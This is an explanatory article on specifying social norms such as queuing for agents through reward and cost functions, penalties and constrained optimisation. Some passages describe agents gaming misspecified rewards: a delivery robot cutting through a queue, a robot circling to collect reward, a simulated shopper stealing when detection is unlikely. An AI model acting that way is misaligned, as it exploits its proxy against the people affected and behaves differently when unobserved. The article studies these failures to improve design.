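# Specifying social norms for agents through reward and cost functions

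## What a social norm is and what a reward or cost function does

A social norm is a shared rule of behaviour, such as waiting one's turn in a queue, that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of breaches. Agents (systems that observe their surroundings and pick actions) such as delivery robots, self-driving cars and software built on language models now act among people who follow such rules. The designer of an agent often writes or learns a function that scores each step the agent takes, and the agent's software looks for behaviour with the best total score. The function is called a reward function when a high total is good and a cost function when a low total is good. Specifying a social norm for an agent means putting the norm into that function.

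### What makes a rule a social norm

The word "norm" covers a good deal: what most people do, what the law demands, what somebody privately thinks right. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), separated these by asking what people believe and prefer when they comply. Her formal definition stands in the book's opening chapter, *The Rules We Live By*. Take a rule R, a type of situation S and a population P. R is a social norm in P if a large enough part of P meets two conditions:

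1. They know that R exists and applies in situations of type S.
2. They prefer to conform to R in those situations, provided they believe (a) that enough of P conforms to it and (b) that enough of P expects them to conform.

Bicchieri calls belief (a) an empirical expectation and belief (b) a normative expectation. Each person has their own threshold for how many people are "enough", and what matters is whether they believe it has been reached. A norm in this sense can exist while nobody follows it; people follow it once enough of them hold both beliefs. Some people also need to believe that others might punish or reward them, with anything from gossip to ostracism. For others the expectation alone is sufficient, so sanctions are an optional part of the definition, though they matter later because agents can learn from them.

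Queuing is a good example of a social norm. Someone who walks up to a ticket counter knows the rule about joining at the back, has seen people follow it for years, and believes that those already in line think newcomers should follow it too. So they would rather wait than push in, though they would probably rush the counter if everyone else did. In *Queuing Among U2 Fans*, Helweg-Larsen and LoMonaco (2008) studied U2 fans waiting overnight for good places on a concert floor, giving them scenarios in which people cut in line. They concluded from two experiments that norms of procedural justice, here first come, first served, influence how a queue works.

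The proviso in condition 2 matters because Bicchieri uses "social norm" only for situations where people's interests conflict but everyone can gain by cooperating. Her standard case is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In her version, both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Defecting gives a player more whatever the other does (4 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so two players who care only about the payoffs end up with 1 each.

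A norm of cooperation changes how the players rank these outcomes. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), players with the right expectations rank mutual cooperation first, mutual defection second, defecting against a cooperator third and cooperating with a defector last. Cooperating is now the best reply to a cooperator, but defecting is still the best reply to a defector. Whether players cooperate therefore depends on how likely they think the other player is to follow the norm, and seeing a defection can change their minds.

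The two expectations also distinguish social norms from habits, conventions and laws. Brushing one's teeth in the morning is a habit: nearly everyone does it, but hardly anyone does it because others do. Driving on the right is a convention. Drivers want to do what other drivers do to avoid a crash, and nobody has to give anything up to comply. A ban on bribing officials is a law, which a government writes down and backs with formal penalties. Bicchieri imagines a society that has such a law but no matching social norm, where bribery is widespread and tolerated even though many people personally condemn it.

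Moral norms are harder to separate from social norms, but Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, offers a rough test based on whether other people's violations excuse one's own. Someone can reasonably excuse not paying dues by saying that nobody else pays, but a soldier can't excuse an atrocity by pointing out that others joined in.

Behaviour alone is a poor guide to whether a group has a norm. Bicchieri describes Turnbull's study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who repaired leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer to help and leave them owing a favour. An observer who counted favours would have found few and might have concluded that the Ik had no norm of reciprocity, even though they worked at night because of that norm.

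Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood define norms through attitudes rather than compliance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a norm exists where a significant share of a group holds attitudes that support a principle and a significant share knows this. Their account does not separately require people to expect others to comply. Bicchieri's account has a practical advantage for designers because it includes the conditions under which people would drop a rule, and a machine that works among people has to cope with those situations too. In *Alignment is social*, the economist Gillian Hadfield (2025) argues that norms are the shifting outcome of how a group behaves, so developers cannot collect them once as data and load them into a model. If Hadfield is right, any function a designer writes reflects a group's norms only at one point in time.

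### Rewards, costs and returns

Suppose a delivery robot is crossing a station hall and a queue of people stands between it and its destination. Going through the queue takes 10 seconds, and going around it takes 18. The designer, who wants parcels to arrive promptly, has given the robot a cost of 1 for every second of travel and no other costs.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, supplies the vocabulary for this. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, here the positions of the robot, the people and the destination. An *action* is what the robot does next, such as rolling forward for a second or turning left. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. An agent that follows a policy from start to finish produces a *trajectory*, one complete run of states and actions, $\tau = (s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2, \dots, s_T)$. The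 reward function $R$ gives a number to each step, and the *return* is the sum of those numbers. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write the return of a trajectory as $G(\tau)$. If $r_t$ is the reward that $R$ gives to step $t$, given the state, the action and the state that follows, then:

$$G(\tau) = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_{T-1}$$

One policy can produce many trajectories, because people move unpredictably and wheels slip. The usual score for a policy $\pi$ is therefore its expected return, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[G(\tau)]$, the average return over the trajectories it might produce. An optimal policy is one with the highest score.

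A cost is a reward with the sign reversed. Researchers in motion planning and control theory mostly speak of minimising costs, while those in reinforcement learning speak of maximising rewards, and Knox and colleagues treat the two design problems as equivalent. The robot's trip through the queue has a total cost of 10, or a return of −10, while the trip round it has a total cost of 18, or a return of −18. The robot cuts through the queue because that route has the lower cost and the higher return, and neither total includes a term for the people standing there.

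Unlike a change of sign, other changes to the numbers can alter the robot's behaviour. Suppose the designer wants to avoid negative rewards and adds 2 to each one. The robot now earns +1 per second, for a total of 10 if it goes through the queue and 18 if it goes round. It would go round only because the longer route earns more, and it would score higher still by driving in circles and never delivering the parcel.

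The function also depends on what the state contains. If the robot's software records people simply as obstacles, the state represents a queue the same way as a row of bollards, so the designer cannot penalize crossing one without penalizing crossing the other.

Many agents also *discount*, which means that they count later rewards for less. The agent multiplies the reward that comes $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1:

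$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives two reasons for doing this. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task never ends, and it favours reaching a goal sooner: with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. For the robot, with one step per second, the effect looks like this:

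| Route | Time | Return without discounting | Return with $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the queue | 10 s | −10 | −9.56 |
| Round the queue | 18 s | −18 | −16.55 |

The ranking stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 8 to about 7. Heavier discounting makes an agent short-sighted. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a harm 18 seconds ahead counts for only 15% of its size, which is a problem if the harm is annoying a crowd of people at the end of the trip. If a task has a known end, the designer can leave out discounting by setting $\gamma = 1$, as in the robot's figures of 10 and 18.

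### Planning with a cost and training on a reward

Some agents use the reward or cost function while they run, and others use it only beforehand. The formula can be the same in both cases, but the effect of a designer changing it depends on when the agent uses it.

A planner uses the cost function at run time. Typical planning software generates a set of candidate paths, predicts with a model where each would lead, adds up the cost along each one and sends the robot along the first stretch of the path with the lowest total. A moment later it repeats this with fresh sensor readings. In the station hall it would compare 10 with 18 and steer into the queue. If the designer adds a cost for passing between people, the next plan takes it into account.

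The reward function shapes a trained agent's policy during training. Over many practice runs, often in simulation, a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its expected return. *Reinforcement Learning* describes two broad ways to do this. The algorithm can estimate the return from each action in each state, and the agent then picks the action with the highest estimate. Or the algorithm can adjust the policy directly to raise the expected return. After training, the robot needs only the policy, not the reward function, so a designer who changes the reward has to train the robot again.

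Planners and trained policies fail in different ways. A planner that wrongly predicts people will step aside underestimates the cost of cutting through a queue. A trained policy depends on the situations that came up in training. If a robot never met a queue in simulation, it was never penalised for crossing one, however carefully the designer wrote that cost, so its behaviour at its first real queue is hard to predict.

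Many language-model agents learn their behaviour through training. Hadfield describes and criticises a common method in which developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train the model on those preferences. Other designs combine training and planning. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent learns from experience how the world responds to its actions, and can then use that learned model to search ahead much as a planner does.

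### The proxy and the true objective

The *true objective* is what the designer and the people affected want. For the delivery robot, it includes prompt delivery, safety, the comfort of the people in line, keeping the company welcome in the station, and much that nobody has thought to mention. Presumably nobody at the company wants the robot to push through queues. The *proxy* is the reward or cost function that the designer wrote or learned to stand in for the true objective. The robot's proxy is elapsed time.

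In an empty hall the proxy works, because the shorter route is better. It fails when people line up across that route. Going through the line still scores 8 better on the proxy than going round, so software that optimises the proxy sends the robot through, though most people would say it should go round. A better optimiser does not help because, as Knox and colleagues point out, even a perfect optimisation algorithm is only as good as the measure it optimises. A robot that sometimes failed to find the gap between two people would come closer to doing what most people want.

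For most tasks, nobody can solve this problem by writing down the true objective. For driving, Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. A designer has to find all such attributes, measure each one, and combine them into a single number. The result should also suit passengers, cyclists, residents, manufacturers and regulators, whose interests carry different weight in different places. The robot's designer faces a smaller version of the same problem. The person waiting for the parcel, the person third in line and the station manager would probably not value 8 seconds equally.

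The designer still has to include the norm in the proxy, perhaps as a penalty that the robot may choose to incur or as a hard constraint that it may not break. With these numbers, a penalty for crossing the queue has to be greater than the 8 that the robot saves by crossing. The rest of the text follows the designer's task, starting with what the queue norm requires of a robot.

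## Working out what the norm requires, and why it resists a formula

Before the designer can set a penalty for cutting the queue, they have to define it. It can mean cutting in, which is taking a place ahead of people who came earlier, or cutting through, which is passing between two people on the way to somewhere else. The robot in the station hall cuts through whenever a line stretches across its route. It might also cut in if it has to hand over the parcel at the ticket office counter.

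### Drafting the rule

The simplest draft covers crossing: *do not pass between two people who are standing in a queue*. The robot's software then has to identify who is in a queue. People looking at a departure board may stand in a row without waiting for anything. People in a real queue may sit on their suitcases, leave a gap for others to pass, or hold a numbered ticket and stand wherever they like. They form a queue because they are waiting for the same thing and agree on who goes next, and a camera records neither fact directly. The designer could define a queue by visible features, such as three or more people less than a metre apart and facing the same way, but the software would then miss the people on suitcases and count those at the departure board as a queue.

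This draft also lets the robot drive round the end of the line and stop at the counter in front of the first person. So the designer adds the rule *do not take a place ahead of anyone who arrived earlier*. Most people would probably give this rule if asked, but they also accept many exceptions to it. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) wrote 25 scenarios about people who wanted to skip a line at a deli, a bathroom or an airport security check, and asked participants whether each was acceptable. Among the 301 participants who passed an attention check, the share who approved varied by degrees from one scenario to the next. If they had been applying a simple rule against cutting, nearly all of them would have disapproved in every scenario.

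An obvious repair is to let people skip the line if they don't want what the line is for. A deli customer who has dropped a spoon could then ask for another, while one who wants to buy a second soda would have to queue. Awad and colleagues labelled every scenario by this test and found that the repaired rule still could not explain the answers. Applied strictly, it would require a diabetic who urgently needs sugar and someone about to vomit to wait, because both want what the people in line want. People can also disagree about what a line is for. A deli line might be for buying food, or for anything that needs the cashier.

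The participants also rated how much better or worse off various people would be if the person cut in, and what would happen if everyone in that situation did the same. Of these ratings, the last correlated most strongly with approval. This is a problem for a cost function that scores one trip at a time, because it gives a trip the same cost however many robots are cutting in. One robot slipping through a queue bothers hardly anyone, but forty robots doing it all day would be a nuisance.

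The designer could list exceptions, but some of them, such as being waved through, need conditions of their own. If a passenger in the middle of the line steps back and beckons, the robot can cross, because the person it would disturb has agreed. If the passenger at the front beckons the robot to the counter, everyone behind waits longer, and the passenger at the front can't consent for them. Awad and colleagues expect written rules to fail when they are too general for an unusual case. The robot could instead learn the exceptions from examples, but Awad and colleagues expect that approach to fail when an exception looks nothing like the training examples.

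A list that works in the station may also be wrong elsewhere. In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) showed 80 people pictures of places such as a library, a beach and a restaurant, and asked them to type what people are supposed to do there or are not allowed to do. The researchers took the ten most common answers of each kind for each of eight places. Of the 80 things people were supposed to do, 70 came up for only one place. Prohibitions carried over better, with 37 of 80 unique to one place, but they give an agent less guidance, since a robot that must not cross the queue still has to work out whether to go round, wait or ask to pass.

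Even within one place, the rule depends on what people expect of each other. Suppose station staff announce a platform change and the queue breaks up into a crowd. People no longer expect each other to wait their turn, and a robot that keeps looking for the back of the line will get in their way. The rule also depends on who arrived first, which the robot can't tell from a single snapshot of the hall.

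Norms change over longer periods too. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 everyday norms and compares the answers with data from twenty years earlier. People had become more permissive overall, but less permissive about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. A designer therefore can't update an old list of norms by relaxing them all a little.

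The norm may also conflict with other norms. The route around the queue may run along the textured paving that blind passengers follow, and the robot would have to block it. The draft doesn't specify which norm should yield. In *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems*, Singh and Singh (2023) describe a tension for any responsible agent, which must respect the norms that apply but must also depart from them when following them unthinkingly would lead to worse outcomes.

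Following the wording of a norm can also defeat its purpose, often called its spirit. If the robot is bringing paper for the ticket printer, and nobody in the queue can buy a ticket until the paper arrives, going to the back of the line obeys the rule but holds up everyone the rule exists to protect. *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) includes a related scenario in which someone has waited and been served, but their apple turns out to be rotten. Going straight back to the counter breaks the wording of the rule, though this person has already waited their turn. An agent that optimises a literal rule can also exploit the gap between the rule's wording and its purpose to avoid the norm altogether.

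### How people fill the gaps in a contract

A human courier could manage with the instruction "take this to the ticket office, quickly". Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain why by comparing a reward function to a contract. If a contract specified a worker's payment for every action in every possible situation, and someone could enforce it, the worker would always do best by doing what the employer wanted. Economists call this a complete contingent contract. A reward function that assigned the right number to every state and action would have the same effect on a robot.

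Economists and legal scholars have recognised for decades that people can almost never write such a contract. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain the reasons and find a parallel for each in reward design. The examples in the right-hand column apply these reasons to the delivery robot.

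| Why a contract has gaps | Parallel in reward design | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The parties can't foresee everything | Neither can the designer | A queue curls round a street musician's audience |
| Thinking through and drafting more terms is costly | So is more engineering | The designer skips the rare case of two queues that cross |
| A court could not observe or verify the condition | No known method can learn or implement it | The software can't tell a wave at the robot from a wave at a friend |
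| The parties plan to renegotiate | The designer plans to revise the reward | The company waits for complaints about the first version |
| The parties leave the gap for a court | The designer leaves it for a third party | The station manager decides disputed cases |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also discuss strategic reasons why contracts are incomplete, such as a party keeping quiet about a gap that favours them. These reasons apply less well to reward design, since designers don't bargain with machines over rewards. The two conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, even with careful engineering.

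Incomplete contracts still work most of the time because people can fill in the missing terms. Suppose an employer pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day a vase is standing in her path. She walks round it, although the contract doesn't mention vases. If she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or get a bad name with other employers, and she would probably feel ashamed. She can predict this, so she acts as though the contract included a charge for breaking the vase. Lawyers call such additions implied terms. The employer can leave them out because he expects her to work them out, and a court can decide if the two disagree.

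A robot given only the same pay formula would knock the vase over if that were the quickest way, just as the delivery robot goes through the queue. People can complain about the robot or glare at it, but their reactions don't affect its return unless the designer included them in the reward function.

Adding a term for vases would not solve the problem. The boxes might contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, in which case nobody would care about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred to those same people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want researchers to build machines that, like the worker, can predict which actions a community would judge wrong and assign a cost to those actions. They don't propose loading a community's norms into a machine, an idea that Hadfield also rejects in *Alignment is social*.

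They acknowledge that the analogy is weak in one respect, because workers have interests of their own that the contract must counteract, while a designer chooses the robot's goal. But they argue that the same conflict appears once the proxy differs from the true objective.

In the meantime, designers can also borrow from contract theory. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that when one part of a job is easy to measure and another isn't, it can be better to weaken the incentive for the measurable part. Their example is paying teachers a fixed salary, because teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect creative problem-solving. The delivery robot's designer can measure seconds exactly but courtesy only roughly. If the designer cuts the cost of a second from 1 to 0.25, the detour round the queue adds 2 to the total cost instead of 8. The robot would then take the detour even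 if the designer had badly underestimated the penalty for crossing and set it at 3.

### One number for preferences and norms

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield distinguish learning a community's norms from learning individuals' preferences. Malle and colleagues illustrate the difference with coffee. Many people put milk in their coffee without demanding that others do the same, but they do demand that others line up to buy it.

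Malle and colleagues define a norm by five things: a community, a context, an action, how strongly people demand or forbid the action, and how many of them comply. A reward function can reduce all five to one number. Suppose the designer sets a penalty of 10 for crossing the queue, because passengers disapprove, and a penalty of 10 for passing close to the flower stall, because its owner dislikes robots. The robot's software treats the two identically. But the stall owner can waive the stall penalty just by saying so, and no single passenger can do that for the queue penalty. If the queue breaks up, the queue penalty should disappear and the stall penalty should stay. At another station, probably only the queue penalty still applies.

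A designer could make each penalty depend on all these circumstances, and Malle and colleagues criticize only reward functions "without further differentiation". A function with enough detail in its state can give the right number in each case. But the number 10 doesn't show why it is 10, so someone who knows the reason has to set it again whenever the circumstances change. Malle and colleagues report that Arnold and colleagues proposed supplementing reinforcement learning with explicit statements of what is required and forbidden.

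Explicit statements also help when norms conflict. If the cost function assigns 6 to blocking the textured paving and 10 to crossing the queue, the robot blocks the paving. The total cost doesn't show that the robot broke one norm to keep another. *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* argues that agents whose norms are only implicit can represent a choice between actions but not a conflict between norms, so they can't give a genuine explanation of what they did.

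### Rules that benefit nobody directly

A designer cannot rebuild the queue norm from measurable harm alone. If the robot slips through a wide gap in the line, it delays no one and takes no one's place. A cost function based on measurable harm would assign this zero cost, even if people in the line were offended.

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call a rule "silly" if following it gives nobody else a direct material benefit, and "important" if it does. They stress that silly rules can mean a great deal to the people who follow them. Their examples include the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, whose men smoke every part of their arrows, even the feathers, and use only dark feathers. On nine foraging trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used 9. These habits do little for hunting, but they are norms. The one man who makes very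 long arrows with bright feathers is mocked and doesn't socialise with the rest of the village.

To find out what such rules might do for a group, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 agents. In each round the agents pair up, one as a possible victim and the other as a bystander, and an outsider decides whether to break a rule. Some agents are punishers, who always act against violations and pay a small cost each round to signal this. The outsider obeys if the bystander is a punisher and otherwise breaks the rule. When the rule is important, the victim gains 1 if the outsider obeys and loses 1 if not. When it is silly, the victim gets 0 either way. If a share $\theta$ of the group are punishers, the average value of an important interaction to the victim is:

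$$\theta - (1 - \theta) = 2\theta - 1$$

Membership therefore yields a positive reward only if more than half the group are punishers. The agents don't know $\theta$, so they estimate it from the bystanders they meet. They can also leave the group permanently and receive 0.

Silly interactions come on top of the important ones. If 90% of interactions are silly, an agent has ten interactions for every important one, and each of them gives information about $\theta$ without the risk of losing 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied the share of silly rules, the cost of signalling, the true share of punishers and the agents' starting beliefs. They tested three situations:

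| Situation | True share of punishers | Starting estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable group | 60% | 60%, held firmly | As signalling costs rise, groups with more silly rules shrink and collapse more often |
| Shaken confidence | 60% | 60%, held loosely | With cheap signalling, about 75% of groups with 90% silly rules last 250 time steps, averaging 50 members; groups with fewer silly rules lose most of their members, even if they survive |
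| Real decline | 40% | 60%, held loosely | With cheap signalling, groups with many silly rules mostly collapse within a few time steps; the others take much longer |

Starting beliefs affect how much one observation changes an agent's estimate of the share of punishers. An agent with a firm estimate begins as if it had already seen 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers, so one more non-punisher lowers its estimate from 60% to 30/51, or 59%. An agent with a loose estimate begins as if it had seen 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers, so one more non-punisher lowers its estimate to 1.2/3, or 40%, and the group no longer looks worth staying in. Silly rules provide many more observations, which correct such early mistakes at little loss. In the third situation, leaving quickly is the right decision, because the victim loses 0.2 on average in an important interaction.

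These benefits depend on signals reducing a punisher's payoff only slightly. At 0.02 per signal, a punisher in a group with 90% silly rules loses 0.2 for every important interaction, which is all that the interaction is worth to the victim when 60% punish. Groups like this collapsed quickly. The model is also very simple, and its agents never change type, so it gives a possible reason for silly rules but doesn't show how much they matter in a real station.

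The distinction affects how much weight designers should give each rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a robot that can't follow every rule at once should compromise on the silly ones first, so it needs to know which those are. It should also expect silly rules to differ more from place to place, since they can vary for any reason or none. But ignoring them could do harm. Passengers who see strangers respect a line when nothing is at stake may trust them to respect it when a train is about to leave. The researchers ask whether large numbers of machines that ignore silly rules would weaken that trust, and leave the question open.

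### What language models already know

The strongest reply is that modern language models are trained on a vast amount of text about how people behave, and could supply the implied terms. A robot could query a model about whether it is acceptable to take printer paper straight to the counter. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wrote before such models were available.

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview. They had 555 Americans each rate 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and asked language models to predict the average ratings. GPT-4.5 was off by 0.68 points on a typical scenario, and none of the 555 people's own ratings were as close to the average. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5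 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each beat at least 98% of the people. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because they were predicting the group's judgement while the people were giving their own, but a robot also needs to predict the group's judgement.

Several of the models' mistakes involve context and purpose. Participants rated reading in church 6.43 on average, while GPT-4.5 predicted 2.73. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people were thinking of hymns and scripture, while the models treated reading as a private activity that might disturb a service. All four models also rated mumbling at the movies too low, although mumbling is the considerate way to talk there. The models tended to err in the same direction (their errors correlated at 0.29 to 0.60), so averaging several models' predictions would not remove these mistakes.

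Results across cultures are much weaker. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict the average ratings from the 90-society survey. The models' estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the real ratings. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. For the average scenario, predicted and actual ratings across societies had a correlation of between 0.23 and 0.33, and a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9% of the variation. GPT-5 did far better on kissing (0.62) than on talking (0.07). The researchers suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour. If so, norms about mundane behaviour, such as where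 to stand in a station, are likely to be among the harder ones to predict, though neither study asked about queues.

Asking in the local language raised the correlations by only 0.04 to 0.12. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States was second closest. A company that installs its robot in Algiers without naming the city in the prompt could therefore get roughly the model's estimate of American manners. The survey is an imperfect yardstick because its samples were mostly students and not nationally representative. However, GPT-5 did hardly any better when the researchers asked it specifically about students. Newer models may also have improved on these results.

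So a language model is a reasonable source for a first draft of the missing terms, at least in the United States, but people who use the station need to check the draft. Malle and colleagues propose a procedure in which researchers collect a starting set of norms from the community, the system proposes actions in described situations, and people correct the proposals. This cycle repeats before anyone deploys the robot. Norms that nobody thought to describe may become apparent only once the robot is interacting with people. Even accurate predictions from a model supply only the first of the two abilities that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield asked for. The designer still has to decide whether the robot may trade delay against ratings at all and, if so, how many seconds of delay a rating of 2 out of 9 is worth.

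## Choosing the form: penalty, hard constraint, ranked rules or rules with memory

The form of a norm determines whether the robot may trade courtesy for time. A weighted penalty allows the trade at a fixed rate, while a hard constraint rules it out. The designer can also rank the norm against other rules, or make it depend on what has already happened during the trip.

### A penalty sets a price

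The easiest option is to add a term to the existing cost. Let $T(\tau)$ be the travel time of a trajectory in seconds, $N(\tau)$ the number of times the robot passes between people in a queue, and $w$ the penalty for each crossing. The total cost is then:

$$C(\tau) = T(\tau) + w\,N(\tau)$$

The robot minimises $C$, so it crosses a queue whenever going round would take more than $w$ extra seconds. Going through always takes 10 seconds here:

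| Penalty $w$ | Time to go round | Cost of going through | Cost of going round | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 s | 15 | 18 | Through |
| 20 | 18 s | 30 | 18 | Round |
| 20 | 40 s | 30 | 40 | Through |

A penalty of 20 works like a ban only while the detour adds less than 20 seconds. If station staff put up a barrier and the way round takes 40 seconds, 30 more than the direct route, the robot cuts through again because the penalty for crossing is only 20.

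A penalty of 1,000 would prevent nearly all crossings, but the designer would have to revisit every other penalty. If the penalty for bumping into someone is 500, the robot would bump into a person to avoid crossing a line.

A penalty also deters less if it applies only some of the time. *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) describes a simulated shopper that can buy a trinket that costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 dollars to it, or steal the trinket and receive a penalty of 100 if the shop catches it. Buying yields 30. Stealing yields $60 - 100p$ on average, where $p$ is the chance of getting caught, so an agent that maximises reward steals whenever $p$ is below 30%. Similarly, if the robot's training software detects only a quarter of crossings, a penalty of 20 averages only 5 per crossing.

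People can respond to prices in stranger ways. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a 20-week study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents came late. The parents' contract didn't mention lateness. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. Then six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (less than $3) per child for parents who came more than ten minutes late, and dropped it twelve weeks later. The other four centres never introduced a fine.

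| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 (fine in force) | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations but say they can't tell from their data which is right. Parents may have learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen, such as the centre excluding their child. Or they may have stopped seeing the teacher's help as a favour they shouldn't abuse and started seeing it as a service they could buy. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) describes a follow-up in ten centres with a similar result. Lateness rose most among families who had often been late before the fine.

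Fines don't always have this effect. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d’une sanction*, studied Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris that began fining late parents at its 32 children's centres in 2013. Late pickups fell from about 159 a month to 96. The town had involved parents in designing the scheme and had justified it by the trouble lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Since the study compares one year with the next in a single town, it can't show which of these features mattered.

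Unlike the fine in Haifa, a penalty can't make the delivery robot cross more queues, because the robot has no sense of obligation for it to displace. But the penalty is also the only thing discouraging the robot from crossing, as the fine may have become for the Haifa parents. So a penalty suits rules that the people affected would happily see broken for a good enough reason. The flower-stall owner might accept an occasional close pass if it saves a minute. If passengers would object to the robot crossing their queue whatever the benefit, the designer needs a different form.

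### A limit and a weight that adjusts to it

A *Markov decision process* is the standard model behind reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds a second running total with a limit of its own. For the robot, the designer would write:

$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[T] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[N] \le d$$

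The robot must find the fastest policy whose average number of crossings per trip is at most $d$, the budget. A budget of 0 forbids crossing, and a budget of 0.05 allows one crossing in 20 trips on average. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) bases a method for specifying behaviour on indicator costs, which equal 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise. These costs make a budget easy to interpret, because a station manager can more easily say how many crossings are tolerable than how many seconds a crossing is worth.

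A common way to train a policy under a budget is to let the penalty weight change during training. The changing weight, $\lambda$, is called a Lagrange multiplier. The learning algorithm improves the policy against the cost $T + \lambda N$, measures the average number of crossings, and then updates the weight with a step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\mathbb{E}[N] - d)\big)$$

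The weight rises while the robot is over budget and falls while it is under. Take $d = 0$, $\eta = 2$ and a starting weight of 0. The robot crosses on every trip at first, so each update adds 2. After five updates the weight is 10. Going through now has a total cost of 20 and going round has a cost of 18, so the robot goes round. There are no more crossings, so the weight stays at 10. If the way round takes 40 seconds instead, the weight keeps rising until it reaches 32, and then the robot goes round. The designer sets the budget once, and training finds the weight that enforces it. The robot breaks the rule many times during training, so this training belongs in a simulator.

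A budget above zero is harder to hit. With $d = 0.05$, the weight falls by 0.1 after each update in which the robot goes round and rises by 1.9 after each one in which it crosses. If the robot always takes the route that scores better at the current weight, it crosses in about one update out of 20. That meets the budget averaged over training, but at any moment the policy either always crosses or never does. The designer can damp these swings or have the policy choose its route randomly, crossing on 5% of trips.

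Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers of deep learning systems should use constraints for any requirement that isn't negotiable. One of their reasons is that sometimes no fixed penalty gives the right answer. Suppose the robot can also squeeze past the last person in line, which takes 17 seconds and disturbs people half as much as a crossing, and the station sets the limit at this level of disturbance. The fastest permitted route is to squeeze past. With a fixed penalty, the three routes cost:

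- $10 + w$ for going through
- $17 + 0.5w$ for squeezing past
- $18$ for going round

Squeezing past beats going round only if $w$ is below 2, and beats going through only if $w$ is above 14. No weight satisfies both conditions, so the robot either ignores the limit or takes a longer route than necessary. Ramirez and colleagues prove the same result for a smooth problem, minimising $\cos x$ while keeping $\sin x$ below a limit, where $x$ lies between 0 and $\pi/2$. Any fixed penalty pushes $x$ to one end of the range. Adjusting the multiplier gave the right answer at every limit they tested, provided they damped the updates enough.

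Their second reason is the effort of tuning a penalty. In one example, developers needed a neural network with at least half of its parameters set to zero. Finding a suitable fixed penalty took seven training runs, while a constrained method can solve the same problem in one. They also point out that a limit is a public commitment that anyone can check. Raising a limit from 0 to 0.05 openly relaxes the rule, whereas lowering a penalty from 20 to 12 may look like routine tuning.

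Constraints have drawbacks too. A policy that stays within its limit in training may exceed it in a new station. A limit on the average also doesn't guarantee protection for any particular queue. If the limit is 5%, the robot will cross queues only on the trips where the detour is longest, and those trips may all involve the same crowded platform at rush hour. To protect each queue, a designer has to apply the limit to each trip.

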